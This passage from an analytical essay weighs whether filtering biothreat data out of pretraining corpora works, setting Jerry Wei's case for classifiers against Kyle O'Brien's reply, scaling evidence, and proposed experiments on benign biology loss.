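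The same work found that looser quality filters ease a shortage of data. Quality filters remove badly written or otherwise unsuitable text rather than dangerous text, but they reduce the same limited supply as a biothreat filter. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as it would have. If that is right, removing a tenth of a corpus would hurt more than it did in an experiment that had text to spare.

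The shortage applies mainly to specialised material, and it becomes a problem when a filter has to be broad. At any scale, a developer could easily compensate for a narrow filter that removed a few thousand papers, and could also write new teaching text about vaccines or immunology.

A very capable model should be better than a small one at finding and combining papers, so search tools could make up for more of the lost benign capability at frontier scale. They would also restore more of the dangerous knowledge. To prevent that, the company would need to monitor the model or train it not to help with dangerous requests, and critics of filtering argue that a company that could do this reliably would not need the filter.

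Rathi and Radford give a partial answer. A model that lacks the knowledge has to look it up and reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software much more to detect than a single fluent answer would. This argument seems good for a company that runs its own model, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, which users can run without the monitoring.

### Wei's argument

In a post on X that appears to be from early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote that the company had looked into filtering data on chemical and biological weapons from pretraining and concluded that it wasn't the right fit.

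He acknowledged the appeal of a model that has no dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract or steal. But he gave several reasons why filtering hadn't worked well enough in practice:

- Removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what models could do in those areas.
- Broader filtering had mixed results.
- More research might have improved matters, but success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful for science.
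- Models increasingly do their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering related data as well, but that didn't provide enough assurance against misuse.

Wei wasn't sure that the reduced risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial work in the life sciences. He preferred Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers, because the company can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them. He left open whether filtering might suit other subjects with little legitimate use.

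Wei argues that a narrow filter achieves too little, and that one broad enough to work would reduce benign capability too much. He doesn't claim that a narrow filter does much harm to a model's biology capability.

### Why this fits Anthropic's published result

Wei's account is compatible with the positive result that Chen and colleagues reported in August 2025. Their filter cut the above-chance score on weapons-related questions by a third, which is enough to show that filtering can be selective but not enough to make a model unable to help with a weapon.

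The benign results are also consistent with this, because they come from a high threshold. Removing 90% of the above-chance score, for example, would have required Chen and colleagues to filter much more aggressively, with more risk to performance in chemistry and biology. Wei's broad filter would be roughly that aggressive.

The company may also have used a tougher standard in its later work. Chen and colleagues tested a medium-sized model on multiple-choice questions, while Wei discussed whether to rely on filtering in products, where a model can search, plan and try again.

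None of this shows that Wei is right about the size of the loss. He published no scores, and the most important step in his argument is a forecast. By his own account, Anthropic stopped before it had built a filter that made its models truly unhelpful with weapons, so it can't have measured how such a filter affects their ability in the rest of biology.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien replied in an online discussion in the first half of 2026. He welcomed Wei's account but thought that people needed more evidence before turning for or against filtering. He wanted to know:

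- how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous capability
- whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, or trained on more of it afterwards
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or were realistic tasks written by experts
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

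Each of these details could change the conclusion. Filtering with a broad word list and no replacement text might severely reduce a model's biology capability, while a careful classifier with good replacement text might reduce it very little. Without the details, an outsider can't tell whether Wei's mixed results reflect a limit of filtering itself or the limits of one company's filters.

O'Brien agreed that simple filtering would struggle to be precise. But he pointed out that his team had brought WMDP-Bio scores close to random without notably lowering MMLU biology scores, which suggests that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology. This evidence is weaker than he makes it sound, because the near-random scores came from the cloze version of the test and filtering is least likely to harm college-level understanding.

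O'Brien and Wei also seem to want different things from a model. O'Brien suggested that the general-purpose model in his two-model proposal might be good enough if it stayed useful up to about the first year of a PhD. Wei worried about losing a model's help with real research. Someone could accept all of O'Brien's evidence and still share Wei's conclusion if they thought these models were most valuable for work beyond the first-year PhD level.

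They also discuss different products. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users as Anthropic can, so it may reasonably accept a greater loss of biology capability in exchange for a safeguard that stays with the weights when others download them.

### How much the scaling trends settle

The scaling experiments support O'Brien on one point. In both text and protein models, the gap in target knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The results so far don't support the assumption that filtering becomes less effective as models get larger.

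But they don't refute Wei, because the filtered models still learned more about the target as they grew. Even if the gap widens, a filtered frontier model could still know more about viruses than any unfiltered model in these experiments.

The trends also provide little evidence about how filtering affects closely related subjects. In the series up to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed only distant subjects. It's reassuring that a model can lose nuclear physics without getting worse at virology, but a vaccine researcher needs to know what happens to immunology when a filter removes part of virology.

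That series and the protein experiment also had far more accurate labels than a web filter does, so they can't show how the loss of benign capability changes with model size when a filter discards nine harmless documents for every dangerous one.

Small errors in a trend also become large over 14 doublings of compute. Suppose that at EleutherAI's scale, a filtered model needs about 1.05 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to reach the same loss on immunology papers. If this slowdown grew by 1% with each doubling, it would reach about 1.2 at Grok 4's scale. If it grew by 7%, it would reach 2.7, and well over half of the compute would be wasted as far as immunology is concerned. Experiments with a single run at the largest sizes can't reliably distinguish these two rates.

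A narrow, accurate filter's cost to benign biology seems more likely than not to stay modest in much larger models. There is little reason to expect a few thousand missing papers to matter more than everything else a frontier model is trained on. If the filter has to keep such a model from learning dangerous virology, Wei's pessimism seems at least as plausible as O'Brien's optimism, and nobody has published the numbers needed to decide between them.

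### Measurements that would decide it

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that a developer could measure:

| Disagreement | Measurement | Result that would support Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Does narrow filtering do too little? | Compare a strong filtered model with its unfiltered twin on hazardous questions that nobody has published, without tools | The scores are close |
| Does a filter that works have to be very broad? | Train several sizes with several filter widths, and find the narrowest filter that holds target knowledge at a fixed level | The required width, and the loss on immunology and clinical virology, grow quickly with size |
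| Can replacement text protect adjacent knowledge? | Use one filter and replace the removed text with either harmless biology or ordinary web pages | Biology text helps little once the model has seen most papers several times |
| Can models work out what is missing? | Remove every document on a harmless, self-contained subject, then test facts that follow from neighbouring subjects and facts that don't | Larger models recover much of both |
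| Do tools cancel the effect? | Give both twins the same literature search | The gap in target capability nearly disappears |

The second row matters most, and a first version of it would be feasible. One could train models with 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, once without a filter and once with each of four filters. The 25 runs would take about 5 × 10²² operations, less than twice as many as training one EleutherAI model. Running everything three times would take about as much computation as training five such models.

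Models of this size would do badly on expert tests, so the researchers would have to measure loss on papers that the models hadn't seen, with separate results for immunology, vaccine research, clinical virology and the threat knowledge targeted by the filter. They could then set a maximum level of threat knowledge, find how broad a filter each model size needs to stay within it, and measure how that filter affects the other three fields. The series would cover eight doublings of compute, and Grok 4 is another 16 doublings beyond that, so a frontier developer would still need to check the trend with a larger pair of models.

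O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute. He hoped they could do it in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half of the year. No such study seems to have appeared by early October. The closest work since July is by Roland and colleagues on presorted text and by Maiwald and colleagues on proteins. Neither used a filter that had to find dangerous biology in a web corpus.
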